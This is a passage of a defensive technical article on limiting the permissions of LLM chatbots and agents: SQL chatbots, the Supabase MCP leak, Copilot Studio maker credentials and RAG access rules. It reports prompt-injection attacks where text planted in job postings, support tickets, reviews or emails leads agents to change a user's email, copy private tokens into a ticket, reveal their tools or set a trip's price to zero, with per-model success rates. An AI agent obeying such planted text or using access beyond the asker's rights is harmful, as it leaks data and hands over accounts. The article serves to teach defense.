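An attacker can also leave the instructions in the database. In one test, text placed in a job posting made the chatbot tell other visitors there were no jobs. This worked every time on the chain and 60% of the time on the agent. In a more serious test, a visitor asked the agent to describe the postings, and one posting caused it to change a registered user's email address to the attacker's. The agent then answered the visitor's question without mentioning the hostile posting. As in the Instagram case, the attacker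 could then reset the password and take over the account.

The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and four openly available models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent, and Tulu often failed to answer ordinary questions. Both prohibitions failed on the five usable models. GPT-4 was the most resistant. Attacks on it needed more elaborate prompts, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but either revealed traces of the attack or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to any ability to detect attacks.

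### Four defenses and their costs

Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing open-source bookshop application and loaded the application with 212,404 books and about two million reviews. All the attacks worked on the unprotected version. They then tested four defenses, using GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Defense | Attacks it stopped | Average added time |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the account's permissions | Deleting tables, changing records, the email attack | Negligible |
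| Rewrite each query to cover only the user's rows | Printing the table of users, reading another user's data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Put the user's data in the prompt beforehand | Printing the table of users, reading another user's data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Have a second model inspect query results | False answers, the email attack | About 0.4 seconds |

In the first defense, the developer opens two database connections: a read-only one for the chatbot and one with full rights for the rest of the application. The database enforces the restriction, so a prompt's wording cannot change it. This defense adds almost no overhead and would have prevented all the destruction in the study.

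It does nothing about reads, which is why the researchers also rewrite queries. If user 5 asks for every email address, their program replaces the table in the model's query with a smaller one:

```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

Let $T$ be the table, $Q$ the query the model writes, and $\sigma_s(T)$ the rows of $T$ that belong to the signed-in user $s$. The database now computes $Q(\sigma_s(T))$ instead of $Q(T)$. No $Q$ can return a row that the inner selection has removed, just as no patient number could retrieve another person's record from the repaired medical tool. This guarantee depends on the program finding every mention of the table in the query, however unusual the query's syntax.

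Putting the user's data in the prompt means the chatbot no longer needs to query the sensitive table, but does not by itself remove its permission to do so. If the chatbot's database account can still read the table, a visitor may get the model to query it. This defense also becomes expensive when a user has a lot of data, because model providers charge by the amount of text.

The second model is the slowest of the four defenses and offers the weakest guarantee. It checks the rows the database returns and stops the process if they seem to contain an attack. This added between 0.35 and 0.51 seconds to answers that took from 1.6 to 5.2 seconds without it. Injected text can also manipulate the second model, as the researchers acknowledge. But it was the only defense of the four that stopped the false answer about missing jobs, because that attack used only queries the chatbot was supposed to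 run.

### What had changed by 2026

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried simple techniques similar to those of the 2023 experiments and had no success with the newer models in their study. They give no figures for these attempts and did not try to improve the prompts, so this is only modest evidence that such techniques no longer work on newer models. Their main experiment, run in April 2026 and published in August, does not involve SQL.

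They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant answers questions about events. The assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The site also has an administrative interface that can list and delete users. This interface accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so an outsider cannot connect to it, but the assistant can because it runs on the same computer. Making a server send such requests is an attack known as server-side request forgery. The interface has much the same weakness as a database that checks only the chatbot's account, because it accepts requests from the assistant no matter which user prompted them.

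Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested five scenarios on seven models, with ten attempts per scenario on each model. In the four direct scenarios, the attacker typed into the chat. In the fifth, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review that the assistant later read for someone else. The next table shows the successes out of ten for two of the direct scenarios and for a version of the review scenario in which the assistant's instructions also listed permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others.

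| Model | Listing users' data | Deleting a record | Hidden instructions in a review, with a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all four direct scenarios, 143 of 280 attempts succeeded. No attempt succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. GPT-oss and Gemini are more worrying, in a way, because their results were uneven. A developer who tested GPT-oss only for leaks of user data would have seen all ten attempts fail and might have concluded that the assistant was safe, although every attempt to make the same model delete a record succeeded.

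The ten attempts in each scenario took place in a single conversation, so a model could see its earlier refusals on each new attempt. Claude's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on. Ten refusals or ten successes in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than the same results from ten separate conversations.

The written rule did better than the prohibitions of 2023. It stopped every direct attack, as the researchers phrased them, on every model. It failed completely with Llama when the review falsely announced that the list of permitted addresses had grown. Without the rule, Llama had obeyed the hidden instructions in six of ten attempts, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rule made this model more vulnerable. They may be right, but they also added text to the review to get around the rule, and that text could account for the increase.

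The best models had clearly become harder to fool since 2023, when the prohibitions failed on every usable model, but the recommended permissions had barely changed. For chatbots that write SQL, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise read-only accounts, a list of permitted tables, and a program that analyzes each query's structure and rejects destructive commands. They warn against relying on a model's own refusals, because these vary with the model, the provider and the phrasing of the attack.

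### The Supabase support ticket

In a July 2025 demonstration, the user was a developer with every right to the data that leaked, unlike the users in the attacks described so far, who had none.

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server that lets coding assistants work with them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack on this setup devised by the security company General Analysis. In the attack scenario, a business keeps its customer support tickets in a Supabase database that also holds a private table called integration_tokens. The database uses row-level security, a set of rules that limit which rows each account can read or change. In the version in Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, these rules confine customers to their own data and keep support staff out of the sensitive tables. The developer's assistant, which runs in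 the code editor Cursor, connects as service_role, a role that is exempt from the rules.

A customer files a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the developer later asks the assistant to list the latest tickets, it follows those instructions and copies the contents of the private table into a new message in the customer's ticket. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

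The developer had permission to read tickets, read the private table and write replies, so $P_a \setminus P_u$ could well be empty. Checking each call against the signed-in user's permissions, which fixed the medical assistant, would have approved all of these operations. But the assistant was following text written by the customer, who had no permission to read the tokens. The excess appears only when the assistant's permissions are compared with the customer's or with what the task requires, since listing tickets involves neither reading the private table nor writing a reply.

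Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Developers often create this combination by accident when they connect several tools, but Supabase's server provided all three parts by itself. Setting the server to read-only removes the way to send data out, because the assistant can no longer write into the ticket.

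A read-only account would have protected confidentiality in the Supabase demonstration, although it failed to do so in the 2023 study. On the job site in that study, the attacker was asking the questions, so the chatbot's reply delivered the data. In the Supabase demonstration, the reply went to a developer who was entitled to see it, so the attacker needed a database write to get a copy. Read-only mode helps only while the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a tool that sends email or fetches web addresses.

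### Supabase's response and today's defaults

In a public discussion that July, a Supabase engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's process for disclosing vulnerabilities or replied to its messages. The engineer also said that Supabase had added protections a few weeks earlier and that the published attacks no longer worked. Supabase had started wrapping query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them, and had tested this on less capable models.

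Supabase responded more fully in September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company accepts that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, and says that the wrapping and other guardrails reduced the risk without eliminating it. It also reports that no customer is known to have suffered a leak through the server, so the case remains a demonstration.

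The article disputes that the server bypasses row-level security. According to Supabase, the rules remain fully enforced, but the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here. This is technically fair, since the server did not switch anything off. But that enforcement does not protect the owner of the tokens, because a database that correctly applies an exemption for service_role will return every row.

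Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live database that customers use. It admits that many people who build software with AI assistants have no test database and work directly on the live one. It also advises developers to keep manual approval on, so that the assistant asks before each tool call. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well have noticed a request to read integration_tokens, but Supabase warns that people tire of approving calls.

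Since the September article appeared, Supabase has begun hosting the server itself and has introduced narrower access tokens, which developers use to sign in from automated systems. According to Supabase's (2026) notice about the change, a token could previously do anything its owner's account could do, in every project. Scoped tokens began to appear on August 10, 2026, at first without support for the MCP server. By December, according to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens from the company's dashboard were scoped by default and worked with the server, although developers could still create full-access tokens. Full-access tokens also cover projects that their owner creates later. The new permissions can separate one project from another and reading from writing, but they apply to a project's whole database and cannot hide individual tables.

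Developers still have to choose read-only mode themselves. The Supabase code repository recommends it, along with a limit to one project. According to the repository, addresses generated in the dashboard or documentation will include both settings. But the plain server address in its setup instructions has neither, so an assistant using that address can write and can reach every project in the developer's organization. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of the documentation from October 2026 on Snap's own cloud, shows a sample address that also lacks both limits. Every group of tools except file storage is on by default, including the one that runs any SQL.

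A newer feature asks for confirmation before running destructive SQL, if the developer's software supports such requests. It might not have stopped the 2025 attack, because the harmful write was an INSERT that added a message without destroying anything. Snap notes that SQL not classified as destructive runs without this warning.

Supabase has also relaxed its advice on live data. In May 2026, it still told developers not to connect the server to production. The October version allows it when a task requires production evidence, with read-only mode, a single project and the narrowest query that will do. This is probably closer to how people work, but it makes the settings more important, because the advice doesn't protect a developer who skips them. In both versions, Supabase tells developers not to give the server to customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. For an application's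 own users, Supabase offers a separate server that connects through the application's ordinary data interface. The company's 2025 plans described that approach as a way to use a developer's existing permissions and row-level rules.

### Three accounts for a product-recommendation bot

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of database account matters. An online shop's database has one row for each of its 2,000 products, 1,000 customers and 8,000 orders. The shop's chatbot uses SQL written by the model to recommend products to signed-in customers based on their past orders. When a customer with six past orders asks for a suggestion, the task requires reading 2,000 product rows and six order rows, or 2,006 operation-row pairs.

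| Account | Pairs held | Excess reads | Excess updates and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rights | 33,000 | 8,994 | 22,000 |
| Read-only | 11,000 | 8,994 | 0 |
| Read-only with row-level security | 2,007 | 1 | 0 |

If a chatbot connects to the database through an account that has full rights, a customer may be able to get it to change prices, cancel another customer's order or empty the customer table. The account can also add rows and drop whole tables.

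The read-only account prevents all of that but, as in the clinic example, still allows every excess read, because it limits which operations can be run, not which rows can be read. A customer who asks what the neighbors bought can still receive 7,994 of other people's orders, along with everyone's address.

Developers should restrict the permissions of the chatbot's database account itself. Some instead give the chatbot an account with broad rights and add a filter that accepts only queries beginning with SELECT. This filter doesn't reliably prevent writes, because a SELECT in PostgreSQL can call a function that changes data.

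Row-level security removes nearly all the remaining excess. If each customer has a database login that belongs to a group called shop_customers, the developer can protect the orders like this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO shop_customers;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO shop_customers
  USING (customer_login = current_user);
```

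The last line restricts each customer to rows with their own login name. If the model now queries all orders, the database returns six. This is the same $Q(\sigma_s(T))$ as in the rewritten query, but the database applies the selection, so no outside program has to find the table's name in the model's SQL. PostgreSQL 14, which the 2023 test site ran on, already had this feature, but it was not among the study's four defenses.

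A similar rule on the customer table leaves one excess read, the customer's own address record. The customer is allowed to see it, but the bot doesn't need it to recommend a product. The developer can remove this last excess read by giving the bot no access to the customer table.

The rules have no effect if the chatbot signs in with an account that is exempt from them. PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the owner of a table. A developer who builds the shop and the chatbot under one login may therefore write correct rules, test them with an ordinary customer account and still leave the chatbot able to read everything. The service_role in the Supabase demonstration had this kind of exemption.

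The rule's protection also depends on how the database identifies the customer. Creating a login for each customer is inconvenient, so many applications share one login and store the customer's number in a session setting, which the rule reads. This works when developers write all the queries but is unsafe when a model writes them, because an ordinary PostgreSQL account can change such a setting with a line of SQL. An attacker could get the model to set the number to another customer's before reading the orders. The customer's identity has to come from something the model's SQL cannot alter, such as the login itself.

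Strict rules can also keep the bot from doing its job. A shop may want to say that people who bought one book often bought another, but a bot that can read only six orders cannot work this out. The developer could have a separate program, under its own account, count each night which products sell together and store only the totals. The bot would read the totals without seeing who bought what. The program should leave out very rare combinations, since a pair that only one person has bought could still identify that person.

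None of the three accounts would prevent manipulated recommendations. If the bot reads product reviews, a seller can hide instructions in one that make it praise a product or leave out a rival's, much as the job posting in 2023 made the chatbot deny that there were any jobs. This attack requires only permission to read reviews, which the bot is supposed to have.

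## Workplace agents that run with their builder's credentials

Microsoft Copilot Studio is a product for building agents with little or no code. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, is often an office worker who has never set up a database account. The maker describes the agent's job in plain language, gives it tools that connect to services such as SharePoint or a company database, and publishes it for colleagues, perhaps in the workplace chat program Teams. Like the online shop's developer, who had to choose a database account for the recommendation bot, the maker has to choose which account the agent uses, and one option is the maker's own sign-in.

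For a tool that needs a sign-in, a setting named "Credentials to use" lets the maker choose between user credentials and maker credentials.

### One question under each setting

Suppose a payroll officer at a company of 500 people builds an agent that answers questions about leave. Its tool fetches employees' records from the personnel system. The officer can read all 500 records, and everyone else can read only their own. A colleague asks the agent how much leave their manager has left, and the model calls the tool with the manager's employee number. The model makes the same call whether the tool uses the officer's credentials or the colleague's.

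If the tool uses user credentials, the agent needs the colleague's own access to the personnel system. Microsoft's guide for administrators explains that the agent shows a sign-in card unless the person has already signed in to the service. The call then runs under the colleague's identity, and the personnel system denies it because the colleague is not allowed to read the manager's record.

If the tool uses maker credentials, no card appears. The agent uses the connection the payroll officer authorized while building it, so the personnel system treats the request as the payroll officer's and returns the record. If the tool fetches whole records, the model also receives the manager's salary and home address. The personnel system's log names the payroll officer as the requester, even if the officer was away at the time.

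Let $P_m$ be the permissions that the maker holds and the agent's tools can use. Under maker credentials, the excess for a user $u$ is

$$P_m \setminus P_u,$$

which for this colleague is 499 reads of other people's records. Under user credentials, the application holds only the user's permissions during the call, so it has no excess over the user. It may still have more than the task needs, and the Supabase demonstration showed that hostile text can misuse permissions that belong entirely to the user.

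The people who build agents often have more access than the people who use them. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a bot in the chat program Slack that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the bot connects with its maker's Jira account, guest subcontractors who can normally see only a few Slack channels can ask it about any ticket the maker can read. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for controlling privileged access, but the mechanism it describes matches Microsoft's own account.

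### How sharing spreads the maker's access

When the maker is an agent's only user, maker credentials give no excess permissions, because $P_m \setminus P_u$ is empty. Excess appears when the maker shares the agent. If the payroll officer shares the leave agent with ten colleagues, they gain a total of 4,990 excess reads. If the officer shares it with all 499 colleagues, the total is 249,001, although neither the tool nor the officer's permissions have changed. If the officer also turns off the agent's sign-in, anyone with the link can ask it questions, including outsiders who are entitled to none of the 500 records.

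In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations that its security researchers had observed in agents. In the opening example, someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent and connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The builder decides the agent doesn't need a sign-in because it is "only" shared internally and the data belongs to employees anyway. No security team receives an alert. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

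Six of the ten concern permissions. Three of them (broad sharing, missing sign-in and maker credentials) compound one another in the payroll example. They are also hard to separate in practice. Microsoft describes user credentials for tools as an option for agents that authenticate their users. An agent without a sign-in cannot identify its user, so a maker who removes the sign-in will probably have to give the tool stored credentials too.

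Hard-coded secrets, the fourth, are passwords or keys that a maker pastes into an agent's logic, often while trying to get a connection to work. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can copy them. This can be worse than maker credentials, because a colleague who copies a key can use it in any program to do everything the key permits, while one who uses the maker's connection through the agent can do only what the agent's tools allow. Microsoft advises makers to keep such secrets in Azure Key Vault, its storage service for credentials, and have the agent fetch them when it runs.

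The other two develop over time. Dormant agents are ones that people have stopped using, and Microsoft's search queries flag published agents after 30 days without activity. A colleague or an attacker can still call these agents, and if one of an agent's tools uses maker credentials, the call runs with the maker's permissions. Ownerless agents are ones whose maker has left the organization or lost their account. They may keep running and accessing data, but nobody is responsible for checking whether their permissions still suit their purpose.

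According to Microsoft, administrators can cap how many people a maker shares an agent with and decide whether makers may give colleagues the role of viewer or editor. A viewer can use the agent. Microsoft notes in its governance guidance that an editor can also change, publish and share it. If a payroll officer makes a colleague an editor because the colleague offered to improve the wording, that colleague can also decide who else gets access.

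### Which setting is the default

If most makers leave the setting alone, the default determines how many agents have this problem. Published accounts disagree about what the default is. In the February list, Microsoft says that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default and warns makers who switch. But in the same list, it says that makers may use their own credentials for convenience "because it is the default setting of certain tools." BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker credentials when someone sets up a tool. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without qualification that the product defaults to the creator's credentials.

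Much of the conflict disappears once one separates the kinds of tool.

| Part of the agent | Whose credentials it uses by default |
|---|---|
| Connectors and automated flows | The user's |
| Computer use | The maker's, but the maker can switch to the user's |
| Event triggers | The maker's, with no alternative until a preview announced for July 2026 |

Connectors are ready-made links to services such as SharePoint, and flows are automated sequences of steps that an agent can start. Microsoft listed user credentials as the default for connector actions in early 2025, and its guide to the automatic security scan lists the same default for connectors and flows. Agents also require a Microsoft sign-in and are shared with no one by default. If a maker changes any of these settings, the scan warns them before they publish the agent.

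Computer use is a tool that operates a Windows machine through the screen, by clicking and typing. In documentation for the preview version, Microsoft marks maker credentials as the default and warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the author's access on that machine. The tool moved from preview to general release in May 2026, according to Microsoft's release plan. Defaulting to maker credentials is riskier for computer use than for a connector, because a connector offers a list of named operations, while computer use can by default operate any website or program on the machine.

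An event trigger starts an agent when something happens, such as an email arriving, rather than when a person asks a question. This raises a separate difficulty because there may be no user present.

For ordinary connectors, then, Maxwell-Stewart's unqualified statement does not match the documentation, though he may have seen something the documentation omits. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) describes an agent connected to ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. A few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned him that publishing the agent would use his credentials. By January 2026 that warning had gone, and the agent was prompting his colleagues to sign in with their own ServiceNow accounts. The default may have changed around the end of 2025, or Duffy may have set up the earlier tool differently, but one forum post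 is not enough to tell which.

"Default" also has two meanings here, which a hurried reader could easily confuse. Microsoft's administrator guide states that both kinds of credentials are enabled by default, which means only that makers may choose either one. "Default" can also mean the kind that Copilot Studio selects in advance.

Maxwell-Stewart also says that the controls that would contain the problem are all opt-in. That is true of the controls that stop a maker, but the sign-in requirement and the warnings are on by default. A warning helps a maker who changed the setting by accident, but it does little when the maker has a reason to change it. Duffy's colleagues had no ServiceNow accounts, so when a coworker pointed him to the "Credentials to use" setting, he switched it to maker credentials, and the agent worked.

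An administrator can check a company's agents directly with search queries that Microsoft supplies. The queries list published agents that use their author's sign-in, and MCP tools that use maker credentials.

### When a maker's credentials are reasonable

Microsoft recommends maker credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code or getting a weather forecast. Everyone who can use the agent is entitled to that information, so $P_m \setminus P_u$ contains nothing that matters as long as the tool can fetch only phone numbers or forecasts. Microsoft recommends user credentials for data that only certain people may see, or for work the agent does on a user's behalf.

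Duffy's case is in between. He had read-only access to ServiceNow, which he judged sufficient for the tool's purpose. Like a read-only database account, this protects integrity, but whether it protects confidentiality depends on what the tickets contain. A list of broken printers is harmless, but the same system might hold reports about a colleague's conduct or an unrepaired security flaw.

The maker's account is usually a poor choice even for harmless data, because it also has permissions unrelated to the agent, and a more general tool could later use them. A dedicated account avoids this. 365community.online's *Secure Your MCP Server with Service Principal Authentication for Copilot Studio* explains how to connect a tool through a service principal, a kind of service account, and then set the tool to "Maker provided". Copilot Studio still shows the same label, but the credentials no longer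 belong to a person, and an administrator can restrict them to the one table the agent needs.

### A free holiday from a travel agent

Some agents serve people who cannot sign in to the underlying service, such as a company's customers. The maker then has to give the agent stored credentials and find another way to limit what each customer can access. A test by the security company Tenable shows what can happen without such limits.

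Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the company's researchers built in Copilot Studio and connected to a SharePoint file of invented customers and credit card details. The agent could create, fetch or update a booking, and it had a price list for extras such as spa days. The researchers gave it restrictive instructions, and at first it refused to list its tools. It listed them all when a researcher sent a message formatted to look like agent instructions.

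The agent's builders had given it a SharePoint action called "get item" instead of "get items", expecting that customers would see only one booking at a time. When a researcher simply asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent ran the action three times and returned all three, including the card details. Limiting an action to one record per call doesn't limit how many calls an agent can make, and nothing checked whether the bookings belonged to the person asking.

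The researchers then asked the agent to change the price of a trip. They had given it the update action so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but the action could write to every field of a booking, including the price. The agent changed the price from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable reports a demonstration without a success rate, and it sells a product for monitoring AI systems. However, the two permission errors are plain from the agent's design and would exist with any model. The agent had access to too many records and to too many fields within a record.

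### Permissions by record and by field

The earlier counts treated a whole record as one object. To describe Tenable's free trip, an object has to be a single field of a single record. A permission then has three parts,

$$(\text{operation}, \text{record}, \text{field}),$$

so that updating the dates of booking 23 and updating its price are different permissions.

A hypothetical travel company has 1,000 bookings, each with five fields: the traveler's name, the dates, the number of guests, the price and the card number. A customer who wants to change a trip needs six permissions: to read the first four fields of their own booking, and to update the dates and the number of guests. The table compares four ways to set up the agent's account.

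| What the account can reach | Permissions held | Excess reads | Excess updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field of every booking | 10,000 | 4,996 | 4,998 |
| Needed fields of every booking | 6,000 | 3,996 | 1,998 |
| Every field of the customer's booking | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Needed fields of the customer's booking | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The company needs to restrict both the bookings and the fields that the account can access. Restricting the account to the customer's own booking removes nearly all the excess permissions, but one of the three remaining updates is to the price, so the customer can still travel free. Restricting only the fields protects every price and card number, but any customer can still read other people's travel plans and change their dates.

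Many databases can enforce the restriction on fields directly. In PostgreSQL, a developer can write:

```sql
GRANT UPDATE (travel_dates, guests) ON bookings TO travel_agent;
```

If this is the only update permission the account has, the database rejects any command to set the price. Row-level security can also limit the agent to the customer's own booking. For data stores that cannot set permissions on individual fields, Tenable recommends splitting the data. The company could keep prices in a separate list that the agent can read but not change.

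The price has to change when a customer adds two guests or stays another week, but the customer must not be able to choose the new price. The developer can have the update tool accept only dates and a number of guests, then have ordinary code calculate the price from the company's rates and write it under a separate account. Because the model never supplies the price, a customer cannot get a lower one by manipulating the model.

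### Blocking maker credentials and what it costs

Companies keep Copilot Studio agents in environments, which are separate areas with their own data and policies. For each environment or group of environments, an administrator can choose whether makers may set agents to run with the maker's credentials, the user's, or either. If the administrator allows only user credentials, every tool of every agent there, including agents already in use, switches to them at once. The rule covers connectors, built-in actions and flows, and it also rules out other stored credentials, such as API keys.

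This control would fix the leave agent without anyone finding it first. It would work even if the payroll officer had dismissed every warning, because the officer could no longer select the unsafe option. However, an administrator has to turn the control on, and Microsoft was slow to finish it. The preview began in September 2025. In a notice reproduced on the website itelio, Microsoft promised general availability from October 30 of that year, but a later notice gave the date as August 25, 2026, with the control still off by default.

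The control has drawbacks even when people are present. Colleagues without an account in the connected service, like Duffy's, can no longer use the tool. Microsoft's list of supported channels shows that user credentials for tools work in Teams, SharePoint and a company's own website, but not in a mobile app. In Teams, single sign-on can spare people the repeated sign-in cards, according to Microsoft's guide to connections.

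Blocking maker credentials disrupts scheduled and background agents the most. When an agent checks invoices at two in the morning, no user is there to sign in. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks maker credentials, agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event fail because they have no credentials. An administrator who turns on the control for the whole company could therefore secure the leave agent but also stop the overnight invoice run. Putting background agents in a separate environment avoids this, although they still use maker credentials and need tight limits on sharing.

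Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a newer control that stops makers from sharing or publishing agents that rely on unsafe identities such as maker credentials. Makers can still build and test with their own sign-in. Microsoft scheduled a preview for July 2026 and general release for September. If the control works as described, it should prevent the 249,001 excess reads in the payroll example without affecting agents that only their makers use. It would still block some harmless agents, such as one that looks up phone numbers, unless an administrator can make exceptions.

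### Whose permissions apply when nobody is there

Blocking maker credentials does not settle what a background agent should use instead. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, as of mid-2026, a trigger could use only the maker's credentials, and an agent running without a person needed them for every action that required a sign-in. Makers received a warning before publishing such an agent, because people who later chatted with it might be able to use the maker's access.

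A stranger may also be able to use the maker's access. One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that adds information from incoming emails to a database. Anyone who can email the address it monitors can start the agent, which then runs with the maker's permissions. Through indirect prompt injection, the sender could use that employee's access without opening the chat.

An agent that does work for one person, such as sorting their inbox each morning, can use that person's permissions even while they are asleep. Microsoft planned to begin previewing triggers that run with end-user credentials on July 30, 2026, according to a notice that itelio reproduces. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) lists January 2027 for the general release of shared autonomous agents. When an agent runs with end-user credentials, an attacker who sends a hostile email could misuse only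 the recipient's access, though that access could still be extensive and the recipient would not be watching.

Other work doesn't belong to any one employee. A shared invoice mailbox serves a whole department, so processing it with one clerk's permissions would be arbitrary. Microsoft has begun to give agents their own accounts for this kind of work. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced agent accounts for recurring business processes in October. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* adds that supported agents can have a Microsoft 365 account, with a place in the organization chart and scoped permissions.

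Every new Copilot Studio agent has received its own identity since July 2026. Microsoft's *New and improved* says that this identity helps administrators apply access controls to individual agents. But an agent with its own identity can still contain a tool that connects to the payroll system with its maker's sign-in and permissions.

An agent with its own account no longer needs access to its maker's mailbox, files or payroll, and it can keep working legitimately after the maker leaves. Its actions can also be logged under its own name rather than the maker's. For an invoice agent that has no users to chat with, an account limited to the invoice mailbox and the accounts ledger comes close to least privilege. But if fifty employees can also chat with the agent, the account becomes a shared service account like the clinic's, and the agent needs a separate check on what each employee may see.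 If an administrator copies the maker's permissions to the new account, the logs improve, but the agent can still read and change everything it could before.

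## Document assistants that retrieve what a user should not see

The software that prepares a company's documents for an assistant needs its own permissions, as does an agent that works with no user present. Many workplace assistants answer from copies of thousands of files. A program made those copies in advance, using an account that belongs to none of the people who will ask the questions. SharePoint, where many companies keep their documents, has a list of who may open each file, but the copies have such a list only if a developer arranged for it.

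### From files to an answer

Document assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called an indexer reads each document, cuts it into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores the passages and their embeddings in an index. When an employee asks a question, the application converts the question into an embedding, finds the few passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from these passages, often with links to the source documents.

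How closely a passage matches a question doesn't depend on whether the user is allowed to read it, so a salary list matches a question about salaries equally well whoever asks. Arceo and Narsing (2026) call this the relevance-authorization gap in *Securing the Agent*. This gap makes accidental disclosure easier than in the medical assistant, where the model had to supply the number 2 to get patient 2's record. An employee using RAG can receive a restricted passage just by asking about its subject, without naming the file or knowing it exists.

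### Where the access rules get lost

The indexer must read every file users might ask about, so administrators are tempted to let it read everything. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a narrower permission, Sites.Selected, which limits the indexer to SharePoint sites an administrator has selected. If the payroll site isn't selected, its files aren't indexed. But within the selected sites, the indexer still reads files that most employees cannot open.

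SharePoint's access rules also don't apply to a passage stored in another system. In the same guide's design, the indexer therefore copies each document's permitted users and groups into the index, and the search compares them with the identity of the person asking. Microsoft supports up to 1,000 such entries per SharePoint file in Azure AI Search and warns that the product may not enforce permissions beyond that limit. If the missing entries only grant access, some people will be unable to find a file they are allowed to open, but the omission won't expose the file to anyone unauthorized.

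An assistant that relies on copied access rules can reveal a file to someone who has lost access to it. Microsoft offers a remote connection that honors SharePoint's document-level rules directly, and an indexed one that copies the access lists when it first reads the documents. With the indexed connection, according to Microsoft, the rules take effect once the index has synchronized them. If a file's owner removes an employee from its list on Monday and the index picks up the change on Friday, then for four days the assistant can answer that employee's questions from a file that SharePoint would refuse to open. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ SharePoint (indexed) knowledge source is now generally available* (2026) announced expanded document-level permissions in November, but copied rules can still be out of date between updates.

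Deleting a document may not remove its copies either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 studies of ways to protect RAG systems. One of these studies, *Ghost Vectors*, found that a common type of index can keep embeddings after marking them as deleted. Until somebody rebuilds the index, an attacker with access to it can turn those embeddings back into text. The recovered text was far from complete, scoring about 0.21 on a measure of overlap where an exact copy scores 1.

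### Two employees, five documents

A developer who has kept the access rules must still decide when to apply them. In a hypothetical company, Ana works in sales and Ben works in personnel. Both ask the assistant what will happen to the Leeds office next year. The assistant gives the model the two documents that best match the question.

| Document | Match | Ana may read it | Ben may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
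| Plan to close the Leeds office | 0.92 | No | Yes |
| Redundancy costs for Leeds | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Notice about the Leeds lease | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Leeds sales targets | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Travel policy | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

The application can remove forbidden documents before it searches, remove them from the search results afterwards, or leave them in and instruct the model not to reveal them. The model receives the forbidden documents only in the last case.

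| Method | When Ana asks | When Ben asks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | Lease notice, sales targets | Closure plan, redundancy costs |
| Filter after retrieval | Nothing | Closure plan, redundancy costs |
| Ask the model to withhold | Closure plan, redundancy costs | Closure plan, redundancy costs |

Let $D$ be the whole collection, $A_u$ the documents that user $u$ may read, and $\text{top}_k(X)$ the $k$ best matches in $X$. The model's input contains

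$$\underbrace{\text{top}_k(A_u)}_{\text{filter before}} \qquad \underbrace{\text{top}_k(D) \cap A_u}_{\text{filter after}} \qquad \underbrace{\text{top}_k(D)}_{\text{ask the model}}$$

Both filters keep the model's input within $A_u$ for any question. But filtering afterwards leaves Ana with no answer, even though she is allowed to read two documents that mention Leeds.

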